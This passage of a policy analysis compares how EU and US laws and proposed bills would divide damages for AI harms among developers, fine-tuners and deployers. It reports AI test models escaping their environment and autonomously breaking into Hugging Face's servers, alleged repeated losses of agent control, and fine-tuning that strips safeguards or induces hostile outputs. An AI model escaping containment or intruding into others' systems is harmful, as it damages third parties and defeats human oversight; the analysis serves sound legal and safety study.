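The modifier escapes liability if it proves that the defect was in a part it did not change. This defence makes sense for a garage that replaces a car's brakes. But fine-tuning can alter numbers throughout a model, so a fine-tuner would often struggle to identify an unaffected part.

Under the European Union directive, a manufacturer has "control" while it can supply updates, and also if it authorises or consents to a modification. It then remains liable for defects that the modification causes. The directive's preamble limits this a little, because a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connected component or service merely by making the connection technically possible.

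### One third of the training compute

Under the EU's AI Act, a fine-tuner can also take on a developer's regulatory duties. According to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider, and so takes on these duties, only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the fine-tuner can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for any other model.

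This threshold doesn't determine who pays damages. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines apply only to the AI Act and are not legally binding. A fine-tuner that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes. One that stays far below it may still make a substantial modification under the Product Liability Directive, and would then owe damages as a manufacturer.

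The threshold would be a poor test of danger if courts used it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one of OpenAI's leading models on about 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time when asked selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

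For a model of a given size, the computing power used in training rises roughly in proportion to the amount of data. If a model was trained on the equivalent of 15 trillion words, a fine-tuner would need another 5 trillion to reach the threshold. Six thousand examples of 500 words each total 3 million words, less than a millionth of that amount.

The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the one-third threshold, and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. A high threshold spares thousands of small businesses from paperwork. But if a damages rule used the same threshold, almost no fine-tuner would become liable as a manufacturer, and fine-tuners would have little reason to check whether they had broken the model's safeguards.

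It is also unclear who must keep the AI Act paperwork up to date when a smaller change makes a model riskier. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the duty stays with the original provider, even though the Act doesn't require the fine-tuner to tell the provider about the change. The guidelines don't specify whether a series of small modifications should be counted together.

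Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a better test, which considers both computing power and whether the change adds or increases risks. They would use it for both laws, so that a new provider under the AI Act would always be a new manufacturer under the directive. A single test would be easier for companies to follow, but assessing risk would take more work than measuring computing power.

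Hacker and Holweg also suggest keeping a copy of the original model. After an accident, investigators could test whether the original produces the same harmful output. If it doesn't, the fault probably lies with the modification or the way someone used the model. That result is useful evidence, but it shouldn't automatically clear the developer. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, the original model would have passed this test, yet its developer might still be the company best placed to build safeguards that survive ordinary fine-tuning.

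### Fine-tuning as reshaping a model

Some proposals would make fine-tuners liable much more readily. Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that existing law wrongly treats fine-tuning as an ordinary use of a model. Zhang calls it "capability reconfiguration", because it changes the limits of a model's behaviour, its risks and the jobs it suits. Liability should therefore follow the ability to control those changes. The proposal has four other elements:

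- a duty of care that lasts through the whole fine-tuning process
- separate liability for the data used
- an objective test of whether the fine-tuner should have foreseen new capabilities
- compulsory disclosure of risks and retention of records

Zhang identifies four kinds of danger from fine-tuning. It can add to a model's existing biases, its effects can spill over into unrelated abilities, and the resulting model can be unsuitable for the setting where a deployer uses it. Responsibility can also become so fragmented that nobody clearly answers for the harm. Betley and colleagues' experiment fits the description of spillover well. A fine-tuner that tests a model only on the task it was trained for, such as handling refunds, could miss a serious change in its other behavior.

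Ball's draft statute goes further and makes anyone who fine-tunes a model the developer of the new version, however small the change. This rule is easy to apply, but it would treat a shop that fine-tuned a chatbot to give its opening hours the same as a company that removed the model's safeguards.

Moving all liability to fine-tuners could also make the original developer less careful. In the running example, the safeguards save a rich developer $100 million a year. Suppose they work equally well in fine-tuned versions, but only the fine-tuners are liable for harms from those versions. Once fine-tuned versions account for more than 70% of the risk, the safeguards save the developer less than $30 million, and it drops them. A rule that added the fine-tuner as a defendant and kept the developer liable for weaknesses it could have fixed would better serve Zhang's concern for control.

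### A deployer that stands in for the developer

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill from Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, concentrates liability on the developer but deals with insolvency in an unusual way. Victims could sue a developer for carelessness in its design or warnings, for breaking an express promise about the product, or for a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

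Under the bill, a substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and that alters the system's purpose, function, design or use. A change that only reduces risk doesn't count. If a substantial modification is the sole cause of the harm, the developer is not liable under the claim that requires no proof of carelessness.

An otherwise innocent deployer can leave the case if the developer is in court and can pay. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed, and can then try to recover the money from the developer. In the running example, a rich deployer could owe $10 billion and recover at most $2 billion. It would have the same $80 million incentive to insist on the safeguards as under joint and several liability, even though it had done nothing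 wrong.

This protects victims well, and it would discourage companies from buying models from developers that couldn't pay for an accident. But it could be very harsh on small deployers. A travel agency can't easily judge whether a developer will be solvent after a disaster, and would probably go bankrupt too.

The bill's rule for shared fault is confusing. When both companies contributed, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that its own conduct caused, but joint and several liability normally means paying for the other company's portion as well. If the fine-tuner in the $100 million example couldn't pay its $30 million, a court would have to decide whether the other company owed it.

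The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, so the guesthouse owner would have a claim in the United States. But the bill lets only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general sue, so an owner who ran the guesthouse as a company might need an attorney general to bring the case.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included similar rules in a March 2026 discussion draft. Deployers that substantially modified a system would count as developers, and the developer and deployer would be jointly and severally liable if both contributed to the harm, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026).

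### Making the developer prove the alteration

The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would make it harder for a developer to blame a fine-tuner. The developer counts as the manufacturer unless it proves that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the developer remains liable. Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes sense because it usually knows more about the original model than the injured person does.

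Routine fine-tuning isn't a substantial alteration under the bill. Nor is any change that the developer knew, or should have known, releasing the model would enable. Researchers have repeatedly shown that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, so a developer would find it hard to argue that this was unforeseeable.

Anyone in the supply chain whose conduct helped cause the harm, including a fine-tuner or deployer, is jointly and severally liable. A company that pays more than its share can seek contribution from the others. Courts would divide the final cost according to each company's causal role, its part in creating the defect and its access to information about the risks.

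A fine-tuner could even count as a frontier developer. The strict liability bill requires both a very large training run and control of a frontier model, but this bill requires only one, so a small company that runs its own altered copy of a frontier model might qualify.

Courts deciding whether the model was defective would consider whether the developer had tested how easily fine-tuning could remove the safeguards. Developers would have to keep test results and records of the model's behaviour for at least six years, and a court could assume that any missing records would have hurt the developer's case. Without such a rule, a developer that kept poor records could benefit from confusion over who caused the harm.

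### Three cases under the four texts

Suppose a property company uses an AI agent to manage the heating in its buildings. The agent restarts a faulty boiler, which injures a visitor. The table shows who could be liable in three versions of this accident. The visitor would also have to establish a defect or some other ground for the claim, except under the strict liability bill, which applies only if the accident is part of a catastrophe.

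| Case | EU Product Liability Directive | AI LEAD Act | Institute's product liability bill | Institute's strict liability bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property company uses a hosted model unchanged | Developer; also the property company if it built the agent or put its own name on it | Developer; the property company only if the developer can't pay or is out of reach | Developer; also the property company if its conduct helped cause the injury | Developer |
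| Another company fine-tunes the model through the developer's service | Developer, if it authorised the change; also the fine-tuner if it supplies the agent as its own product | Developer, if it authorised or should have anticipated the change; otherwise the fine-tuner | Developer; also the fine-tuner if its change helped cause the injury | Developer; also the fine-tuner if it is a frontier developer |
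| A stranger fine-tunes released weights | Stranger, if it supplies the new version commercially; developer, if it released defective weights commercially | Developer, if it authorised or should have anticipated the change; otherwise the stranger | Developer, unless it proves an unforeseeable alteration; also the stranger if its change helped cause the injury | Developer, for foreseeable catastrophes within five years |

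In the hosted case, the property company could have prevented the accident most cheaply by requiring an employee to approve every restart. The AI LEAD Act gives the company little reason to do so, because a court must dismiss it from the case if the developer is present and solvent. The company could still be liable for negligence under state law, but only where that doesn't conflict with the Act. The Institute's product liability bill handles this case better because both the property company and the developer can be liable.

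When a company fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, the developer keeps the weights and can refuse suspicious training data, test the new version and withdraw it. It is therefore reasonable to keep the developer liable even if the fine-tuner chose the data. The European Commission takes a similar view of the AI Act, noting that control of the weights can be important in deciding whether the original provider or its customer modified the model.

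Anyone who downloads the weights can change them without the developer's knowledge, and victims may never identify who did it. The EU directive's exemption for non-commercial open-source software may also leave victims without a claim against the developer. But the directive covers products that a company supplies free of charge in the course of business, so a developer that releases weights to attract paying customers might still be liable. The developer would argue that any defect arose after the release, and a court would have to decide whether safeguards that are easy to remove were defective from the start.

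Under the AI LEAD Act, an ordinary open licence could work against the developer. If the licence lets people modify the model, their changes are authorised and wouldn't count as substantial modifications. Forbidding users to remove safeguards wouldn't help the developer much if it could reasonably have anticipated that somebody would remove them anyway.

### Five years of responsibility for released weights

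Under the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill, a developer that releases a model's weights is liable for five years after the release for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the weights or any model derived from them. The bill's exemption for other companies would cover even a fine-tuner that deliberately removed the safeguards, unless it was itself a frontier developer.

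The strongest argument for this rule is that a developer can't undo the release of a model's weights. A developer that hosts its model can fix a weakness after the first accident, but it can't fix copies that other people have downloaded. Its last good chance to prevent the harm is before release, when it can test whether fine-tuning would bring out dangerous abilities and, if so, keep the weights private.

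The first argument against holding developers of open models liable is that they lack control after release. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains that the Act relaxes some duties for open models because developers give up direct control over later use, so the burden shifts to whoever deploys the model. Teichmann is discussing regulatory duties, but the argument also applies to damages. The developer of an open model can't monitor millions of copies, refuse a dangerous request or make users install an update.

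A developer that releases its model for free also can't charge users to cover the damages it might owe. Suppose a rich developer releases a model that has a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 billion of harm and gives the public $200 million a year in benefits. On average, society is $100 million a year better off, but the developer receives none of the benefit and expects to pay $100 million a year in damages. It would probably keep the weights private. Researchers and small companies would then lose a model they could study and adapt, and the largest developers would face less competition.

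This objection is weaker for models that could help someone cause a catastrophe than for ordinary ones. The bill's threshold for harm excludes everyday accidents, and a government could pay for valuable releases. But the rule will stop some worthwhile releases, and there is no good estimate of how many.

The five-year limit is a compromise with little evidence behind it. It gives insurers and investors a date after which the liability risk ends. Older models may also matter less over time, since criminals could use newer, better ones. But if a model released in 2027 contributed to a catastrophe in 2033, victims might have no claim against its developer under the bill.

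The wording would cause disputes too. The bill's general rule already makes frontier developers, including those that release weights, liable for all catastrophic harm from their models, foreseeable or not. A court would have to decide whether the special rule narrows this. If it does, a developer that releases its weights would be liable for fewer accidents than one that keeps control of them. The special rule also covers a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines. Legislators should fix both points before adopting it.

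### Caps and indemnities in developers' contracts

Companies can reallocate much of this liability by contract. The Future of Life Institute argues that frontier developers push liability onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or repair the model. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 partly support this claim, since they generally capped its liability to a customer at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Customers also had to cover third parties' claims over applications they built with OpenAI's models. OpenAI promised to cover claims that its services infringed intellectual property, except those that arose from the customer's fine-tuning.

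Meta's 2024 licence for its Llama 3 models put more of the risk on users by making anyone who used or distributed the weights agree to cover third parties' claims against Meta arising from that use. This promise is worth little to Meta if it comes from an anonymous hobbyist, but keeping it could bankrupt a small business.

Orrick advises developers to ask fine-tuners for more, including repayment of regulatory fines caused by the fine-tuner's breach. It also recommends requiring fine-tuners to report their changes, accept audits and stay within agreed limits. An indemnity mostly changes who pays, but these other terms could improve safety because they help the developer learn what happened to its model.

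A stranger hasn't signed any of these contracts, so a cap doesn't directly reduce the stranger's claim. But it can limit contribution, which is what one company recovers from another for its share of the damages. Suppose a travel agency pays a developer $20,000 a year, and the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. A court orders the agency to pay a victim $1 million and finds the developer 80% at fault. The agency should recover $800,000, but if the cap covers this claim, it gets only $20,000. If the agency had also given the developer a broad indemnity, it might recover nothing, and it would have to repay the developer if the victim had sued the developer instead.

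The European Union's directive prevents any contract from limiting what a company owes the injured person, but mostly leaves claims between companies to national law. It allows a manufacturer to waive, by contract, its claim against a small software company whose component was defective. A two-person start-up can therefore supply a large company without risking ruin, and the injured person can still collect from the large company.

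The AI LEAD Act would make a term in a developer's contract unenforceable if it waived rights or "unreasonably" limited liability. A cap of one year's fees might be unreasonable after a serious injury, but courts would have to decide case by case. The bill doesn't expressly ban indemnity clauses, so a developer could argue that such a clause left its liability to victims intact and only required the deployer to pay.

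The Institute's product liability bill, like its strict liability bill, would void clauses that make a deployer cover a frontier developer's liability. It would also void terms that waive or limit claims under the bill, and the travel agency's claim for contribution seems to be one of those claims. These bans apply in the courts of the state that adopts them, but a court elsewhere might still enforce the contract.

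A complete ban on indemnities has a drawback. The strict liability bill already exempts deployers, so under a ban, a deployer that ignored the developer's safety instructions couldn't even agree to cover the developer's resulting losses. It would be better to void indemnities only where the deployer took the precautions required by law or contract. This would protect a careful travel agency from the developer's losses but leave a careless one at risk of having to pay them.

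## Comparing the instruments on the same three incidents

Rules for dividing liability matter only when more than one company could be liable. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) describes the break-in as the first publicly documented attack by an AI acting on its own. No fine-tuner or deployer was involved.

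That breach can be compared with two other incidents. In one, an invented case, a small company fine-tunes a model for medical advice, injures patients and goes bankrupt. The other is the $10 billion accident in the running example. The comparison uses these versions of the four instruments:

- Strict liability makes the developer pay for all harm its models cause, including purely financial loss. The developer is jointly and severally liable with any fine-tuner or deployer.
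- The fine is up to 3% of the developer's annual revenue for breaking a safety rule.
- The insurance mandate adds a $5 billion policy to strict liability.
- The bond adds a $3 billion cash deposit to strict liability. Victims can draw on it once they have a judgment or settlement.

### What the breach cost and who has paid

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site, but was still checking whether customers' or partners' data was affected. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were involved. Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the models had reached 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code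 repositories. OpenAI also found breaches of four other services, and Fortune (2026) names Modal Labs as another affected company.

Hugging Face's losses aren't publicly known. Experts consulted for Forlini's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) said OpenAI's investigation used computing power worth $4 million to $15 million, though some or all of it may have come from the existing research budget. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power to help users build cyber defences, so that figure doesn't measure the damage. OpenAI had not agreed by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). The breach doesn't seem to have ruined the business, since Nvidia later agreed to buy the company for $12.9 billion, according to a source quoted in The Information's *Nvidia Agrees to Buy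 Open Source AI Platform Hugging Face*.

At least two lawsuits have followed, neither of them from Hugging Face. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. It wants a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission, but it isn't asking for damages (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). California sued on 16 November. The state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It also wants OpenAI to repay what people and organisations lost, and to pay $2,500 per violation (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

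Both suits rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law, but their reasoning is close to the economic argument about external costs. LASST accuses OpenAI of insisting on "externalizing the harms" of unsafe decisions (quoted in Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The California Attorney General's Office argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). OpenAI says LASST's suit has no merit and that California is singling it out for a problem every major lab has found. As of early December 2026, no settlement, damages award or penalty over the breach was public.

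### How each instrument would have handled it

Strict liability would have helped Hugging Face more by covering financial loss than by removing the need to prove carelessness, because the evidence of carelessness is unusually good. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed models reaching the internet from their test environment, and staff let the tests continue after another alert in June. OpenAI itself concluded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. But negligence law seldom covers purely financial loss. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill probably wouldn't cover the breach either, because the known harm is far below its thresholds. Rhode Island's SB 358 comes closer to covering it, since a human who broke into Hugging Face's servers would have committed a tort.

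A victim must still be willing to sue. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, thought Delangue was hinting that Hugging Face was too small to fight a leading developer in court. A simpler claim would have been cheaper to bring and strengthened Hugging Face's negotiating position even if it never sued.

California's civil penalties wouldn't have given OpenAI much reason to stop the tests. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalty would be $200,000. It would have to count 12,000 for the penalty to reach $30 million, the yearly cost of the safeguards in the running example. Repayment and the surrender of profits could therefore matter much more. A revenue-based EU fine could also be far larger, if the AI Act covers internal tests.

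An insurer might have done more before the breach. If OpenAI had been required to report the May escape, its insurer could have threatened to suspend the policy until the company fixed the problem. The policy would have to cover models under test as well as released ones, and the insurer would have to pay victims even if OpenAI had ignored warnings. Trout's narrow mandate for catastrophic harm would not cover this breach.

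A bond would add little for a company that can pay its debts. It would have changed OpenAI's incentives only if the regulator could keep part of the deposit whenever a model escaped, even if nobody sued.

### A fine-tuner that can't pay

Suppose a company with $5 million in reachable assets fine-tunes a model through the developer's service and sells it to clinics. The fine-tuned model recommends the wrong doses, and 200 patients suffer $500,000 of harm each, or $100 million in total. The yearly chance of this accident was 4%. The developer, which is rich, could have halved that chance by spending $1 million a year on testing medical versions before letting customers use them.

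Under joint and several liability, the patients collect $5 million from the fine-tuner and $95 million from the developer. Testing would save the developer $1.9 million a year in expected damages, so the developer tests. If the fine-tuner bore all the liability, the patients would recover 5% of their losses and the developer would have no legal reason to test. The Institute's strict liability bill wouldn't help these patients, because it requires at least 500 injuries.

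Fines work worst in this case. A regulator that fined the fine-tuner would compete with the patients for the same $5 million. It could fine the developer only for breaking a rule that applies to developers, such as a duty to test fine-tuned versions.

With an insurance mandate, the developer's insurer could pay the $95 million within months. But a flat premium would remove the developer's reason to test. Legislators could require the fine-tuner to carry insurance too. A $25 million policy, the most that Armilla sells to one customer, would let patients collect $30 million instead of $5 million without any payment from the developer. The policy would have to cover claims made after the fine-tuner has closed, since some patients may not discover their injuries for years.

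Requiring a bond from the fine-tuner would probably keep it out of the market. At the rates charged to offshore oil companies with the worst credit, a $25 million bond would cost $1.5 million to $2.1 million a year. The surety would also want at least $12.5 million in collateral, which is more than twice what the company owns. The requirement would stop both careless and careful companies of this size from selling medical advice.

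### The results side by side

In the catastrophe, the developer has $2 billion in reachable assets and $10 billion in annual revenue. The insurance mandate leaves the developer's own assets at risk.

| Incident | Instrument | Who pays | How soon | What victims receive | Did the developer have reason to act beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Strict liability | OpenAI | After a settlement or trial | Full losses, if they sue | Yes, if it expected victims to claim |
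| | Fine | OpenAI, if the rule covers internal tests | Possibly years later | Nothing | Only if it expected a large fine |
| | Insurance | The insurer, after any deductible | Perhaps within months | Full losses, if the policy covers tests | Yes, if the premium or cover depended on containing the models |
| | Bond | OpenAI, from its deposit | Soon after a judgment or settlement | Full losses, if they sue | As under strict liability |
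| Bankrupt fine-tuner | Strict liability | Fine-tuner $5 million, developer $95 million | After a settlement or trial | Full losses | Yes |
| | Fine | Probably nobody | Not applicable | Nothing | Only if it had a duty to test fine-tuned versions |
| | Insurance | Fine-tuner $5 million, developer's insurer $95 million | Perhaps within months | Full losses | Only if testing lowered its premium |
| | Bond | Fine-tuner $5 million, developer $95 million from its deposit | Soon after a judgment or settlement | Full losses | Yes |
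| $10 billion catastrophe | Strict liability | Developer, $2 billion | After bankruptcy proceedings | 20% | No; the safeguards save it $20 million and cost $30 million |
| | Fine | Developer, up to $300 million a year | Before the accident, if at all | Nothing | Yes, if the regulator punishes at least one breach in ten |
| | Insurance | Insurer $5 billion, developer $2 billion | Insurer perhaps within months, developer after bankruptcy | 70% | Yes, if the premium reflects risk; the safeguards save it $70 million |
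| | Bond | Developer, $3 billion from its deposit | Soon after a judgment or settlement | 30% | Barely; the safeguards save exactly what they cost |

Insurance does best in the catastrophe, but no insurer currently offers one developer a policy close to $5 billion. A workable scheme would need a smaller policy, with the rest of the money and the incentive coming from other sources.

### One scheme for all three incidents

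The following combination uses amounts that developers and insurers might be able to supply:

- Developers are strictly liable for physical and financial harm from their models, including models under test. They are jointly and severally liable with fine-tuners and deployers.
- Each frontier developer carries $300 million of insurance above a $100 million deductible. The insurer pays victims first and then recovers the deductible from the developer.
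- Each developer deposits $400 million with the regulator, which returns the money for as long as yearly inspections confirm that the required safeguards are in place.
- If a developer can't pay for an accident, the other frontier developers cover the rest in equal shares, up to a total of $10 billion in damages. They advance the money immediately and recover what they can later.
- A developer that hides an incident owes a fine based on its revenue.

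Hugging Face could claim from OpenAI's insurer without proving carelessness. If Hugging Face's losses were below $100 million, OpenAI would bear them all through the deductible, so insurance wouldn't weaken OpenAI's incentive to prevent them. OpenAI would also have had to report the May escape, and the regulator could have demanded the deposit back. At a 6% cost of capital, the deposit would cost OpenAI only about $66,000 a day, too little to influence a company of its size, so the regulator would also need the power to suspend the tests.

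The patients in the second case would collect in full. The developer would still pay for the $1 million of testing, because its $95 million share also falls within the deductible.

In the running example, the insurer would pay $300 million, the developer its whole $2 billion, and the other developers $7.7 billion. The table prices the scheme for ten identical developers, assuming the other nine already have the safeguards. It also assumes that a policy costs 6% to 10% of its limit, which is Trout's estimate, and that the safeguards lower the premium by the $3 million they save the insurer.

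| Average yearly cost to the developer | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | None | $30 million |
| Insurance premium | $21–33 million | $18–30 million |
| Loss of its own assets | $40 million | $20 million |
| Share of other developers' accidents | $77 million | $77 million |
| Capital tied up in the deposit | $24 million | None |
| Total | $162–174 million | $145–157 million |

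The developer saves a net $17 million a year by installing the safeguards. It would still install them if the insurer gave no discount, or if victims could trace the accident to the developer only a little over a quarter of the time. A careful developer also gets its deposit back, so a small company could avoid tying up the money by passing an inspection before it starts.

With the safeguards, the developer's total is close to the full cost to society, which is $130 million plus the insurer's overheads and profit. A developer whose only model earned $80 million a year would therefore withdraw it. However, each company pays a single share of the cost of other companies' accidents, however many models it has, so this share wouldn't discourage a developer from adding a second risky model.

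The scheme gives developers less incentive to take precautions that inspectors don't require. Cutting the chance of an accident further, from 1% to 0.5%, would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year but save the developer only $11.5 million. The scheme also depends on having enough solvent developers. If there were five instead of ten, each of the other four would owe about $1.9 billion after the accident, nearly everything it had. An AI catastrophe might also reduce the value of all of them at once. Victims of an accident that caused much more than $10 billion of harm would still go mostly unpaid.

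### Signs that a scheme is failing

An insurer that can't tell safe developers from dangerous ones will charge them similar premiums. A regulator could check for this by comparing each developer's premium per million dollars of cover with its results on the same independent tests. If premiums rose with revenue but not with bad test results, insurers would be repeating the failure of cyber insurance. But with only a handful of developers, comparing companies won't prove much. The regulator would learn more by checking whether a developer's premium changes after it fixes a serious weakness or reports an escape.

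A regulator can't always spot a captive from a list of policies, because an outside insurer may issue the policy and then pass nearly all the risk to the developer's captive through reinsurance (insurance for insurers). The regulator would need the reinsurance contracts as well as the policies, and the amount of capital each captive holds against its largest possible claim.

A developer could also move its most dangerous work into an affiliate with few assets. If the developer in the running example moved its model to an affiliate with $100 million, and victims couldn't collect from the parent, the safeguards would save the developer $1 million a year in damages instead of $20 million. Regulators should therefore record which legal entity trains, tests and holds each model, and compare that entity's computing budget with its assets, insurance and guarantees from its parent. They should ask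 for an explanation if an affiliate spends $1 billion on computing but could pay only $100 million in damages, or if a model is transferred shortly before a risky test.

Fines have become a running cost when a company keeps paying them for the same breach. A developer that pays $20 million a year in fines to avoid spending $30 million a year on safeguards saves $10 million a year. To find such cases, a regulator needs to know how long each company takes to fix a problem after a fine and how much it saved by waiting. Company accounts may help if they show money set aside each year for the same kind of penalty.

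Unreported small incidents are the most worrying sign, because insurers and inspectors both depend on incident reports. OpenAI and other companies may have many more incidents than the public knows about. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of agents behaving problematically. The California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena to OpenAI in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state's complaint alleges that the company responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

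A regulator can estimate how many incidents a developer left unreported by comparing two independent lists. Suppose victims and outside researchers report 20 incidents, auditors find 50 in a sample of the developer's logs, and 10 appear on both lists. The auditors found half of the incidents that outsiders knew about, so they probably found about half of all incidents, which suggests a total of about 100. If the developer had reported only 30, about 70 would be missing. The true number is probably higher, because serious incidents are more likely to appear on both lists. If the developer's reports fell from year to year but this estimate didn't, the developer would probably be hiding incidents instead of preventing them.
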